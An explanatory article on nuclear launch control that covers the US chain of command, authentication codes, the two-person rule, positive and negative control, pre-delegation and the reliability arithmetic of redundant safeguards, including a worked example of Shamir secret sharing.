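# Two-person rules, authentication codes and dual-key procedures in nuclear launch control

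## How a nuclear launch order travels and where people can stop it

Nuclear launch control is the set of rules, codes, locks and staffed posts that a government uses to order its nuclear forces to fire and to keep anyone else from firing them. In the United States, the people and equipment that carry such an order are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, including warning satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and ordinary telephone lines. The system connects the president, the only person who can authorize nuclear use, to Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, Trident II missiles on submarines, and bombers.

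Most of this system exists to get an order through quickly, even during an attack, but it also includes designed friction, meaning steps added on purpose so that an act takes more people, time or proof. The best-known example is the two-person rule, which requires at least two qualified people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other, to be present for any critical task. Such friction is part of negative control, the measures that prevent unauthorized use. Positive control covers the measures that make weapons work when their use is properly ordered. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the conflict between the two the always/never dilemma.

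### Warning and conference

In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle borrows another of Feaver's distinctions, between cases in which the military wakes up the president and cases in which the president wakes up the military. The system's builders had the first kind in mind, specifically a surprise missile attack.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room. Duty crews tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, reports that a signal counts as a viable threat only when two independent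 sources working on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, confirm it. This requirement helps guard against common-cause failure, in which a single fault or influence defeats several safeguards at once.

Officers confer over secure links about a missile warning. The conference starts small and draws in more senior people. Except in the most extreme cases, the president joins only if those already on the line think the warning is serious enough. This is the first place where people can stop the process, and according to Chambers and colleagues, up to 2019 they had stopped every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision. In 1979 somebody loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a similar display. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports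 that during one of these alarms, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 220 missiles were incoming, and then that there were 2,200. He was preparing to call Carter when another call ended the alarm.

The two-sensor rule applies to the analysts who assess the attack but not to the president, who, as Knight-Boyle notes, could decide to launch on the satellites' evidence before any radar data arrives.

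### The president's choice

When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge of the war room opens a formal decision conference, and the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options. A military aide who is always nearby brings the "football", a briefcase holding prepared strike plans. Knight-Boyle says it also contains communications equipment, but Blair says it does not. The president can pick a plan, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait.

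The president needs no one else's agreement to order a launch, and the secretary of defense does not confirm the order. The Congressional Research Service records that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Advisers can argue with the president if they are on the call. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that in exercises and real incidents over the preceding decade, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the call.

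To order a launch, the president must answer a challenge from the war room with a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code only proves the president's identity and does not unlock anything. High-level command centers hold the codes that release the weapons, so a president determined to launch would still need officers to write the order and send it.

### The message and the crews

The war room turns the president's choice into an emergency action message, the short coded message that carries a launch order to the crews. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the war plan, the time to fire, an authentication code and an unlock code, which is sent from outside and allows a weapon or missile to accept a launch command. If an attack has destroyed the war room, Strategic Command or one of several aircraft can send the message instead. Because of these backups,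 shutting down one command center would not reliably stop an order.

Each crew checks that the code in the message matches the one on its sealed authenticator, a card kept in a locked safe. For Minuteman missiles, two officers in an underground launch control center then enter the plan and the unlock code and turn their keys together. This sends one launch vote, and a second crew at a separate site must send another before the missiles launch. Each squadron has five crews, so two can launch even if the other three refuse. A submarine launch reportedly requires four officers, including the captain. Blair adds that a submarine would surface to confirm a launch order that arrived without any earlier rise in alert.

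Some weapons have a permissive action link, a lock fitted in or on the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Under a dual-key arrangement, two governments or organizations must both consent before anyone uses the weapon. In Soviet and Russian practice, a blocking code held at a level above the launch crews serves the same purpose as the American unlock code.

Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight. After the crews have acted, bombers are the only part of the force that can still be called back, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020) points out. Bombers take about eight hours to reach their launch points.

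### Three questions a safeguard can answer

Whether a launch order is genuine, whether one person can act alone, and whether the order is wise are separate questions. A safeguard that helps with one may not help with the others, and much of the public argument about launch procedures comes from treating them as one.

The biscuit lets the war room confirm that it is talking to the president, while the sealed authenticator lets a launch crew confirm that its message came from somebody holding the command centers' codes. Blair observes that a crew whose codes match will assume the president gave the order, although the president never had those codes. The crew is therefore trusting the war room, and the codes would still match if the officers there made a mistake or an intruder imitated them well enough.

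The two-person rule, the second crew's vote and the separation of codes from weapons guard against one person acting alone, but they apply only to people below the president. Blair describes the two-person rule in an endnote as prohibiting access or control by any single person "other than the president".

Most launch procedures address only these two questions. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher attributes this to earlier reformers' fears of rogue commanders and of mistakes in silos, on submarines or aboard bombers. Concern about an unwise first strike became central to the reform debate later. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low, but notes that no lock or code prevents a strike that is illegal, based on a misunderstanding or against the national interest, so preventing one depends on people.

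Launch crews are poorly placed to stop a launch order. They sit underground or underwater with almost no knowledge of why the order came, and Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that they presume an order arriving through the chain of command to be legal. The officers in the command center and the head of Strategic Command are better placed because they can see the warning data and talk to the president.

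General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if the president initiated a launch with no attack in progress, officers would ask what was happening and bring in advisers, and would have to refuse an illegal order. He thought it implausible that they would comply without question. Blair was less reassured, because the Pentagon would normally transmit the order straight to the crews and Strategic Command at the same moment, and a cancelling message would almost certainly come too late. They disagree partly because Kehler is describing the conversation before the order is sent and Blair is describing what happens afterward. The check Kehler describes is fragile because the president can end that conversation at any point, and the procedure sets no minimum length for it.

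Officials have sometimes tried informally to add a second person to the launch decision. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order from President Nixon. Milley gave officers a similar instruction around the end of President Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle notes that subordinates were not obliged to follow either instruction, and that Schlesinger or Milley might have had little power to stop an order even after hearing of it.

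Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed a formal check on first use, in which the secretary of defense certifies that the order is valid and the attorney general certifies that it is legal. The first certification would add to the evidence that an order is genuine, which Blair values because an intruder might forge a presidential command. The second comes closer to judging whether the order is wise, but a lawful order can still be a terrible idea. Knight-Boyle objects that officials could dispute whether the rule applied in a given crisis, and that an unelected person would in effect hold a veto.

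### The clock

When missiles are already in flight, every check on a launch order must be completed before they land. No official timetable is public. The figures below come from former officers and outside analysts, and they assume the warning system detects the attack promptly.

| Event | Published time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flight from the other side of the planet | 30 minutes | Blair |
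| Missile flight from a submarine near the coast | 15 minutes | Blair |
| Warning crews' first assessment | within 3 minutes of the first sensor reports | Blair |
| Ground radar detects a long-range missile | about 10 minutes after its launch | Knight-Boyle |
| Briefing of the president | as little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| President's decision | 6 minutes or less in some cases; under 10 | Blair; Congressional Research Service |
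| President's identification | a few seconds | Blair |
| Writing and sending the order | 1 minute; a couple of minutes | Knight-Boyle; Blair |
| Minuteman crew's checklist | a little over a minute | Blair |
| President's order to first submarine launch | about 15 minutes | Blair |

Blair estimates that as many as 400 Minuteman missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. If incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and radar confirmation takes the first ten, a launch before they land leaves fifteen minutes to find the president, assemble advisers, brief and decide. Missiles from a nearby submarine could arrive in 15 minutes, which leaves ten for everything before the launch, including warning. President Reagan wondered in his memoirs how anyone could apply reason in the six minutes he expected to have.

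More time would help against a false alarm, because another sensor could report, a missing adviser could reach a telephone, or the expected impact time could pass without any missiles arriving. If the attack is real, waiting may allow it to destroy the weapons the country meant to answer with. Silo missiles cannot move, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff count them as survivable if they launch before the attack lands. The attack may also target the president and the command posts. Chambers and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of miscalculation. In the first, a president orders a strike because of false warning, bad information or too little deliberation. In the second, the system fails to put a president in a position to order a strike while it would still serve its purpose. A waiting period reduces the risk of the first kind but increases the risk of the second.

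How bad that trade is depends on which weapons have to wait. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off without committing anyone to a strike. Chambers and colleagues argue that even for silo missiles, the pressure to launch before impact would be high only under a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, because hundreds of missiles would remain after a small one. They call such a massive attack extremely unlikely and note that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch before impact. They still recommend keeping the option because it makes a disarming strike less attractive to Russia.

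Blair drew the opposite conclusion from the same forces. He argued that if submarines can wait months for an order, the country doesn't need the silo missiles or the option of launching on warning, both of which are dangerous. He also doubted that the official policy described real practice, since exercises still put pressure on the president to answer immediately. A year later, Chambers and colleagues reported that conference scripts had become more conversational and that training focused less on the massive attack. Both accounts may be accurate, because a more conversational script doesn't change how quickly missiles arrive.

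Taking silo missiles off alert has practical problems too. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that the Minuteman guidance system was built to run all the time and fairly often fails to restart after a shutdown. He also expected that if the United States and Russia both stood down their missiles, a crisis would set off a race to re-alert them, and whichever side finished first would have an incentive to strike. A new missile could fix the guidance problem, but the race would be harder to prevent.

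Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack," in which the president decides immediately whether to retaliate but orders the military to carry out the decision at a set later time. The president would still have to decide under a deadline. Dumbacher expects that concerns about deterrence and allies' confidence will keep the military from adopting it.

Friction can also stop a genuine order from being carried out, as well as delay it. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a Strategic Command instruction that covers testing and scoring the crews' end of the chain. The score is the probability that crews will receive a valid message and perform every action needed to commit a weapon. An extra check at that end adds another step that can go wrong when the order is genuine.

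## Deciding how hard launch should be: positive and negative control

Anyone designing a launch procedure has to decide early which side of the always/never dilemma to favor. Too much negative control, meaning safeguards against unauthorized use, could help start a nuclear war. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, points out that an adversary who thinks a clever first strike could leave an arsenal unusable has a powerful reason to strike early in a crisis. But too little negative control could allow a single unauthorized detonation, and the escalation that followed might threaten civilization.

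Feaver distinguishes systems that fail safe from systems that fail impotent. In both cases the weapons are not launched, but a system that fails impotent has failed to carry out a genuine order. He doesn't think there is one best balance between positive and negative control, because the right balance depends on a country's enemies and technology, which both change.

### Who can fire, and when

Feaver's earlier work sorted nuclear states by who has the ability to fire. Under assertive control, the leadership keeps that ability, for example by withholding codes or warheads from crews. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders have everything they need to fire. This ability is distinct from authority, since a submarine crew may be physically able to launch but not permitted to.

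One difference between assertive and delegative control is what happens if the leadership is dead or out of contact. According to Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, an assertive force then stays idle, while a delegative force "fails deadly", meaning that whoever holds the weapons can still use them. But he argues that this two-way split has misled analysts, himself included. Lower-ranking personnel have to fire the weapons, so every state gives them the ability to do so at some point, and states differ in when. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, builds a similar scheme and adds a middle category, conditional control, for states that hand over the ability early in a crisis.

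| When crews gain the ability to fire | Examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime (delegative) | US submarines in the Cold War; British submarines | Accident or unauthorized use on any ordinary day |
| Early in a crisis (conditional) | Pakistan and North Korea, probably | Confusion and loss of control just as tension peaks |
| Midway through a war (Narang only) | South Africa's plans in the 1980s; Israel in 1973, by some accounts | Too late to win help from an outside power |
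| Late, perhaps after a nuclear attack (assertive) | China, at least historically | The force can't fire back |

Pakistan is Narang's clearest case of a state that changes posture. In peacetime it reportedly stores its warheads apart from their missiles under tight central control. If the Indian army mobilized on the border, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range battlefield weapons and move them toward the front. The weapons might then have few physical controls left, because Pakistan couldn't count on its communications surviving. Narang suggests the country might then have ten "redlines" instead of one, since every brigadier who had a battery but no contact with the capital would have to judge whether the state's existence was at stake.

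An inspector who visited such a force in peacetime would see its controls at their strictest, but the people who received the weapons in a crisis would have little practice with them. Arceneaux adds that the handover could provoke an attack, because an enemy who sees warheads leaving storage may not be able to tell whether the move is a precaution or preparation for a strike. China has accepted the opposite risk, that it could not retaliate if its communications were destroyed. Narang writes that Chinese units practiced attaching and releasing warheads under the conditions that would follow a nuclear strike, and probably gained the ability to fire only when they received the launch order.

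Most of this is inference. Narang says analysts usually deduce a country's control system from its broader strategy, since outsiders rarely see states leave their peacetime postures. The categories can also hide differences within one arsenal. Arceneaux puts Russia in the conditional group and says it keeps warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime. This seems to conflict with *Launch on Warning* (Burr 2001), which describes Russia, like the United States, as keeping its long-range missiles ready for rapid launch. Arceneaux's description may fit Russia's shorter-range weapons better.

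### One phrase with opposite meanings

The official vocabulary is confusing, and a reader moving between documents can easily mistake a safeguard for its opposite. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from a Minuteman wing's public affairs office, Wiese reports that missile officers use "positive control" to mean the ability to launch on the president's order whatever the obstacles, and "nuclear surety" to mean the ability to prevent a launch without that order. Scholars call these two abilities positive and negative control.

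The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) uses "surety" more broadly, to cover safety, security and control as well as preventing any loss of weapon effectiveness, which belongs on the "always" side. The directive's "positive measures" are mostly what a scholar would call negative control, such as safeguards against theft, accidents and unauthorized launch. The directive defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance, so its requirement for measures to "prevent" deliberate unauthorized launching does not imply that such a launch is impossible.

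The oldest use of the term "positive control" is the most confusing, because it named a rule whose main purpose was negative control. Under this rule, which the US Air Force named Positive Control in 1958, bomber crews could not go on to their targets without a positive order.

### The bomber that could turn back

*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) records that in the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, planned on 45 days to go to war. By the beginning of the 1960s it had 15 minutes. The command kept about a third of its force on alert, with fuel and bombs loaded, but a surprise attack could still destroy bombers on the runway. Taking off at the first warning could save them, but the warning might be false.

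The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a declassified top-secret paper from March 1958, describes the Air Force's approach, called "Fail Safe". Before takeoff, crews learned the point on their route where they had to turn around unless they had received a "go" word. The Air Force chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs that he had already instructed the bomber commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defense emergency. The turnaround rule made this early takeoff tolerable because a general could launch the bombers without committing them to an attack.

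The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that the system was renamed from Fail Safe to Positive Control, and Burr reports that President Eisenhower approved it in 1958. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an account from the period, a crew that received the "go" word still had to verify the order with its base, cross-check the message and the radio frequency, and get another confirmation before proceeding. Commanders could still call the aircraft back until it dropped its bombs.

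The important choice was to treat silence as an order to turn back, so the bombers went home even if a radio broke or an attack destroyed headquarters. A false alarm would then mean wasted fuel, wear on the aircraft, some risk of a crash and any Soviet reaction to the planes on radar. Moscow complained publicly about the flights, but according to Time, no bomber had ever reached its turnaround point in an emergency takeoff caused by an unexplained radar signal.

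The same choice could make the force fail impotent. In the Air Force's tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, so about one in twenty would have turned back from a real war. If an enemy had blocked the signal, many more would have turned back. The chief of staff expected better communications to raise the share receiving the word to nearly 100%.

Positive Control depended on crews obeying the rule, so Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was too generous when he called it foolproof. Burr (2010) cites the memoir of Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic interlock to stop its crew from arming and dropping the weapons. The system therefore protected well against a mistaken warning but poorly against a crew determined to attack. It could also do little about a "go" order that headquarters sent by mistake, which is how the war starts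 in the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*.

The Air Force also used the rule for bombers that it kept in the air around the clock. In the first test, at a base in Maine in late 1958, crews heard routine radio messages that required no answer, and a different kind of message would have committed them to combat. Burr notes that the airborne alert program ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, spreading radioactive debris. Those accidents resulted from keeping armed aircraft in the air to be ready for a genuine order, not from a false order.

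### Why a missile can't copy it

Positive Control separated the decision to launch bombers from the decision to attack. Bombers could be recalled after takeoff, so commanders could decide whether to attack hours later, when they knew more. Missiles do not allow this delay, because launching one is the attack. The Air Force memorandum made this point in 1958, when long-range missiles were just arriving. It predicted that early-warning radars would pick up false targets, and said that nobody would want to answer them with missiles "which could not be turned back".

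Any checks on a missile launch therefore have to come before the missile leaves, in the few minutes that warning allows. One response is to stop depending on the warning. In a 1960 paper that Burr reproduces, National Security Council planners doubted that US doctrine would permit launching "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone. They expected the new radars to give at best fifteen minutes' notice, and they wanted sensors that would detect actual nuclear explosions. Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961, put more trust in hardened silos. According to one witness, he told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if avoiding it required 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

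A missile that can survive an attack gives leaders some of the time that the turnaround point gave bomber commanders to find out whether the attack is real. The military never relied on survivability alone. Burr's documents confirm that the US war plan gained a specific launch-on-warning option in 1979.

### Giving the order in advance

Both the bombers and the missiles still needed somebody alive to give the order. Eisenhower dealt with this by giving certain commanders permission in advance, a practice known as pre-delegation. The declassified instructions, quoted in the title of Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, rested on a presidential authorization of May 1957. They allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time for a decision by the president or a lawful stand-in. From Eisenhower's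 presidency to Gerald Ford's, as many as seven senior commanders held some authority of this kind.

Pre-delegation protected against an enemy who killed the president or cut communications with the forces. The alternatives looked worse. A surprise attack could kill many people at once in the constitutional line of succession, which runs through the vice president, congressional leaders and the cabinet, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. If command instead passed automatically down through the military, several people might each believe they were in charge as communications failed and came back. Pre-delegation by written instructions kept the president's legal authority intact and cost almost nothing compared with communications built to survive every kind of attack.

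Preparing a commander to act with every link cut greatly weakened negative control. The commander needs everything required to issue a valid order, and a coded lock that only Washington can open would prevent that. As Feaver and Geers observe, such a commander could therefore make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below. The only safeguard left was the commander's integrity and judgment. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that he would strike first if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack.

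Instructions written years ahead can also be wrong for the crisis that occurs. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers reviewed a plan that, in some circumstances, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Under that plan, the United States could apparently have used nuclear weapons against a country that had taken no part in the attack. The advisers recommended letting commanders respond against only one of the two countries and keeping the response to a conventional attack nonnuclear.

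Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air defense missiles. These weapons have only moments to work, and they would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, so misuse is less likely to start a wider war. Even so, the danger to allied territory worried Eisenhower enough that he took a personal part in the policy.

Wainstein and colleagues, by contrast, describe presidents as reluctant to delegate and officials in the 1960s as studying the issue repeatedly without resolving it. Later declassifications show that delegated authority existed throughout those years. The reluctance was probably real too, since Eisenhower accepted the policy unwillingly. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the arrangements, and as of 2017 the public didn't know whether any survived. The Soviet Union responded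 to the same fear partly with machinery, in the system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand.

### The trade in general form

The choices above follow the same arithmetic. Suppose a launch has to pass through several steps. For each step, let *g* be the chance that a genuine order gets through it, and *u* the chance that an unauthorized attempt does. If the launch needs every step, the steps are in series, and the chances multiply:

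G = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ

U = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

G is the chance that a genuine order succeeds, and U is the chance that an unauthorized attempt does. No factor can exceed one, so an extra step can lower both results but can't raise either. If any one of several routes is enough, the routes are in parallel:

G = 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)…(1 − gₙ)

U = 1 − (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)…(1 − uₙ)

An extra route to launch can raise both the chance that an ordered launch happens and the chance that an unauthorized one does, and it can't lower either. Pre-delegation is a parallel route, and so is the aircraft that can launch Minuteman missiles if the underground crews can't. The second vote required for a Minuteman launch is a step in series, but letting any of several crews cast it adds parallel routes.

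A good step in series stops most unauthorized attempts and hardly any genuine orders. Let *A* stand for the harm to expect from unauthorized attempts if nothing stopped them, and *B* for the harm to expect if every genuine order failed, including the damage to deterrence. Then adding a step is worthwhile when

A × U × (1 − u) > B × G × (1 − g)

Nobody knows A or B with any confidence, so the formula can't settle an argument between a general and a reformer. It does show why adding steps brings diminishing returns: once earlier steps have made U very small, another step can prevent little more, but it can still block a genuine order about as often as before.

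The multiplication is valid only if the steps fail independently. If a single cause could make several steps fail together, an extra step adds much less protection than calculated. Some measures avoid the tradeoff between positive and negative control. Wiese describes a screening program meant to remove both the people more likely to launch without orders and the people less likely to turn their keys when ordered. If the program works, it raises G and lowers U.

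A safeguard's drawbacks are easier to measure than its benefits, because they can show up in test reports. The crew scores that the Nautilus Institute examined estimate part of G, so they can reflect friction that delays or blocks a genuine order. Strategic Command leaves these scores out of its weapon reliability figures, and the overall chance that an order produces a strike remains unknown. U is harder still to estimate, because real attempts are so rare and a safeguard that has worked for decades may leave no record of having stopped anything.

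The steps also change how people behave. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tight restrictions from above give subordinates a reason to invent workarounds so they can do their jobs. Their superiors may not know about or understand these workarounds. A step that crews routinely bypass has a *u* close to one, even if the manual requires it.

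## Requiring two people for every critical act

The two-person rule requires two people for every critical task. It applies to the people who repair nuclear weapons, move them or control access to them, as well as those who turn launch keys. How much protection it gives depends on whether the second person can recognize a wrong act and stop it.

### What the rule requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), amended in 2021, applies the two-person rule to any operation with a nuclear weapon or with components that each military service designates. Both people must be authorized, be able to detect a wrong act, and understand the applicable safety and security requirements. The parent policy, the department's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024), covers unauthorized acts "by physical or digital means" and still relies on the manual for its safety rules.

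The US Air Force calls its two-person rule the Two-Person Concept. Under its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each team member must be certified as reliable, trained in nuclear surety and assigned to the task, and must know the task's surety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. A qualified pair must escort any unqualified person who has a job to do inside. The guard at the entrance can't count as the second member of a team inside.

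A violation occurs when someone alone in the zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. In a team of three or more, one member may go out of sight, for instance into a lavatory, as long as nothing there gives access to the weapon and the others know where that person is. Commanders can count reports of these opportunities even when nobody has attempted to tamper with a weapon.

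Team members who see a wrong act must stop it immediately and report it. They may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that threatens people or the weapon's security, but not in a war exercise. A weapon's own safety rules can also authorize exceptions. The Air Force bars pilots with only interim certification from flying a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may fly one alone. Even in an emergency, the Department of Defense doesn't let anyone release a weapon for use without a valid, authenticated order.

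The response to an airline disaster shows why the second person needs to understand the task. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane. European regulators responded with a rule that a cabin crew member should enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it, but German airlines had dropped the practice by 2017. A flight attendant could open the door or call for help, but usually couldn't recognize a wrong setting on the controls, and so wouldn't qualify as a member of a two-person team under the nuclear rule.

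### Screening the people

The rule also depends on both people being fit for the work and not conspiring. The Personnel Reliability Program, which the Pentagon's manual now calls the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, is supposed to make that more likely. It covers people who handle nuclear weapons, control access to them, or have access to sealed authenticators.

Officials review a candidate's security, medical and psychological records before certifying the person, and continue to monitor them afterward. Trouble at home or at work can lead to suspension or permanent removal. Under Defense Department policy, losing certification is a safety measure, not a punishment, which gives people somewhat less reason to hide a problem. The Air Force also requires at least one member of each two-person team to have full rather than interim certification.

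The political scientist Scott Sagan told Stanford News in 2017 that it is a common error to assume background checks solve the insider problem. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They also discuss Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, who was killed by two of her own bodyguards in 1984. Such cases can't show how often screening fails, because nobody counts the plots it prevented. But Gandhi's killers were two trusted people acting together, and a two-person rule offers no protection if both people want to break it.

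### What a second officer adds

Suppose that a launch officer wrongly accepts an invalid order 1 time in 100. If a launch needs both officers, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept it is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 100 is only an illustration, but the assumption of independence matters more than the exact rate.

Two officers on the same shift have a lot in common. They read the same message, learned from the same instructors and may be equally tired. Suppose that a tenth of each officer's errors come from a cause that misleads both of them. Shared errors then occur at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and each officer makes other errors at a rate of 0.009. The pair wrongly accepts the order at a rate of about

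0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

or about 1 in 900, which is nearly eleven times the rate for independent officers. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction of errors. The table gives rounded results for other fractions and for a third officer whose agreement is also necessary.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Two officers wrongly accept | Three officers wrongly accept |
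|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 170 | 1 in 170 |

If a tenth of errors have a shared cause, a third officer adds almost nothing, because that cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% makes the pair more than five times as reliable. This is one reason training matters, since officers who copy each other's exam answers, as some missile officers did, may also copy each other's mistakes.

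An officer who wants to launch without authority will always accept an invalid order, so stopping it depends entirely on the other officer. In the example above, the chance that both accept the order rises to 1 in 100.

A second officer also makes it easier for a genuine order to fail. If each officer fails to act on a valid order 5% of the time, and their failures are independent, the pair fails

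1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

or 9.75% of the time. Shared causes help slightly here, because some of the failures then overlap. If a tenth of them are shared, the pair fails about 9.25% of the time.

By the condition in the previous section, at the independent rates, adding the second officer is worthwhile only if the expected harm from unchecked unauthorized attempts is at least about five times the expected harm if every genuine order failed. Backup crews change this result because any two of a Minuteman squadron's five crews are enough to launch. If each crew independently fails 9.75% of the time, fewer than two crews act only about 1 time in 2,400. A garbled message that reached all five crews would defeat this backup, because it would be another shared cause of failure.

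### Splitting a code between people

A designer can apply the two-person rule to a secret code by giving each person only part of it. Cutting the code in half is a poor method, because someone holding half of an eight-digit code has 10,000 possibilities left to try, compared with 100 million for an outsider.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person's share is another point on the line. In a two-of-three scheme, three people hold shares and any two can recover the secret.

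Take 42 as the secret, and let the dealer, who prepares the shares, choose a slope of 17 at random. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The line is

f(x) = 42 + 17x (mod 97)

and the shares are

f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76, f(3) = 93

Suppose the holders of the first and third shares meet. The value rises by 93 − 59 = 34 over two steps, so the slope is 17. Going back one step from the first share gives 59 − 17 = 42. The other two pairs get the same answer.

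Someone who has only the first share knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 97. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 59. If it were 60, the slope would be 96, because 60 + 96 = 156, which is 59 more than 97. Exactly one slope fits each of the 97 possible secrets. The dealer was equally likely to choose any slope, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than before.

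For this to work, the dealer must choose the slope at random and allow zero, since excluding zero would let the first holder rule out 59 as the secret. The modulus must also be prime. With 96 instead of 97, the second share would be odd exactly when the secret was odd, so its holder could rule out half the possible secrets. A real scheme also needs a much larger prime, because a secret between 0 and 96 is easy to guess.

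Two-of-three sharing reduces the risk that a missing person blocks a genuine order. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, a scheme that needs two particular people fails 9.75% of the time, while two-of-three fails about 0.7% of the time. But two-of-three sharing also gives conspirators three possible pairs instead of one. If each holder has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being corrupt, the chance that a corrupt pair exists rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,400.

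The basic scheme doesn't detect incorrect shares. If the third holder reported 95 instead of 93, the first and third holders would calculate the wrong secret, 41, and get no warning. Once two people have combined their shares, either may be able to remember the whole code. The two-person rule therefore has to cover the place where they combine the shares and use the result.

Physical barriers can enforce the same division more simply. US rules for storing cryptographic keys call for containers with two combination locks, and no one person may know both combinations. The historian Wellerstein (2018) explains in *Two-man rule* that the two launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. The distance means two people must act, but one officer may still turn a key just because the other did.

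### Can more people make a system less secure?

Sagan took up a broader version of this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to calls for more guards at US nuclear sites. He argued that adding guards can backfire in three ways. An added guard can introduce a shared fault, guards can shirk because they expect a colleague to do the job, and an organization that feels safer can take more risks.

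Sagan used aircraft engines to illustrate shared faults. Adding engines makes a plane less likely to lose all its power but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys it. Similarly, each additional guard can help keep watch but could also be an insider threat. Defense Department rules reflect both concerns by requiring at least two people for a weapons operation while limiting the total to the minimum needed.

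In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the security scholar Bunn (2004) agreed with Sagan that guards aren't independent machine parts, but showed how much Sagan's result depends on the numbers he used. In Sagan's shirking model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, the force is 75% effective with one guard, 84% with two, 83% with three and 0% with six.

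Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of plausible size. Bunn found multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers presumably don't believe that the sixth guard makes the rest useless.

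He also pointed out that a very small force may not have enough people to run a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. One traitor could decide a fight between five guards and three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards. That argument is weaker for a launch crew, because a traitor with access to a launch switch doesn't have to win a fight.

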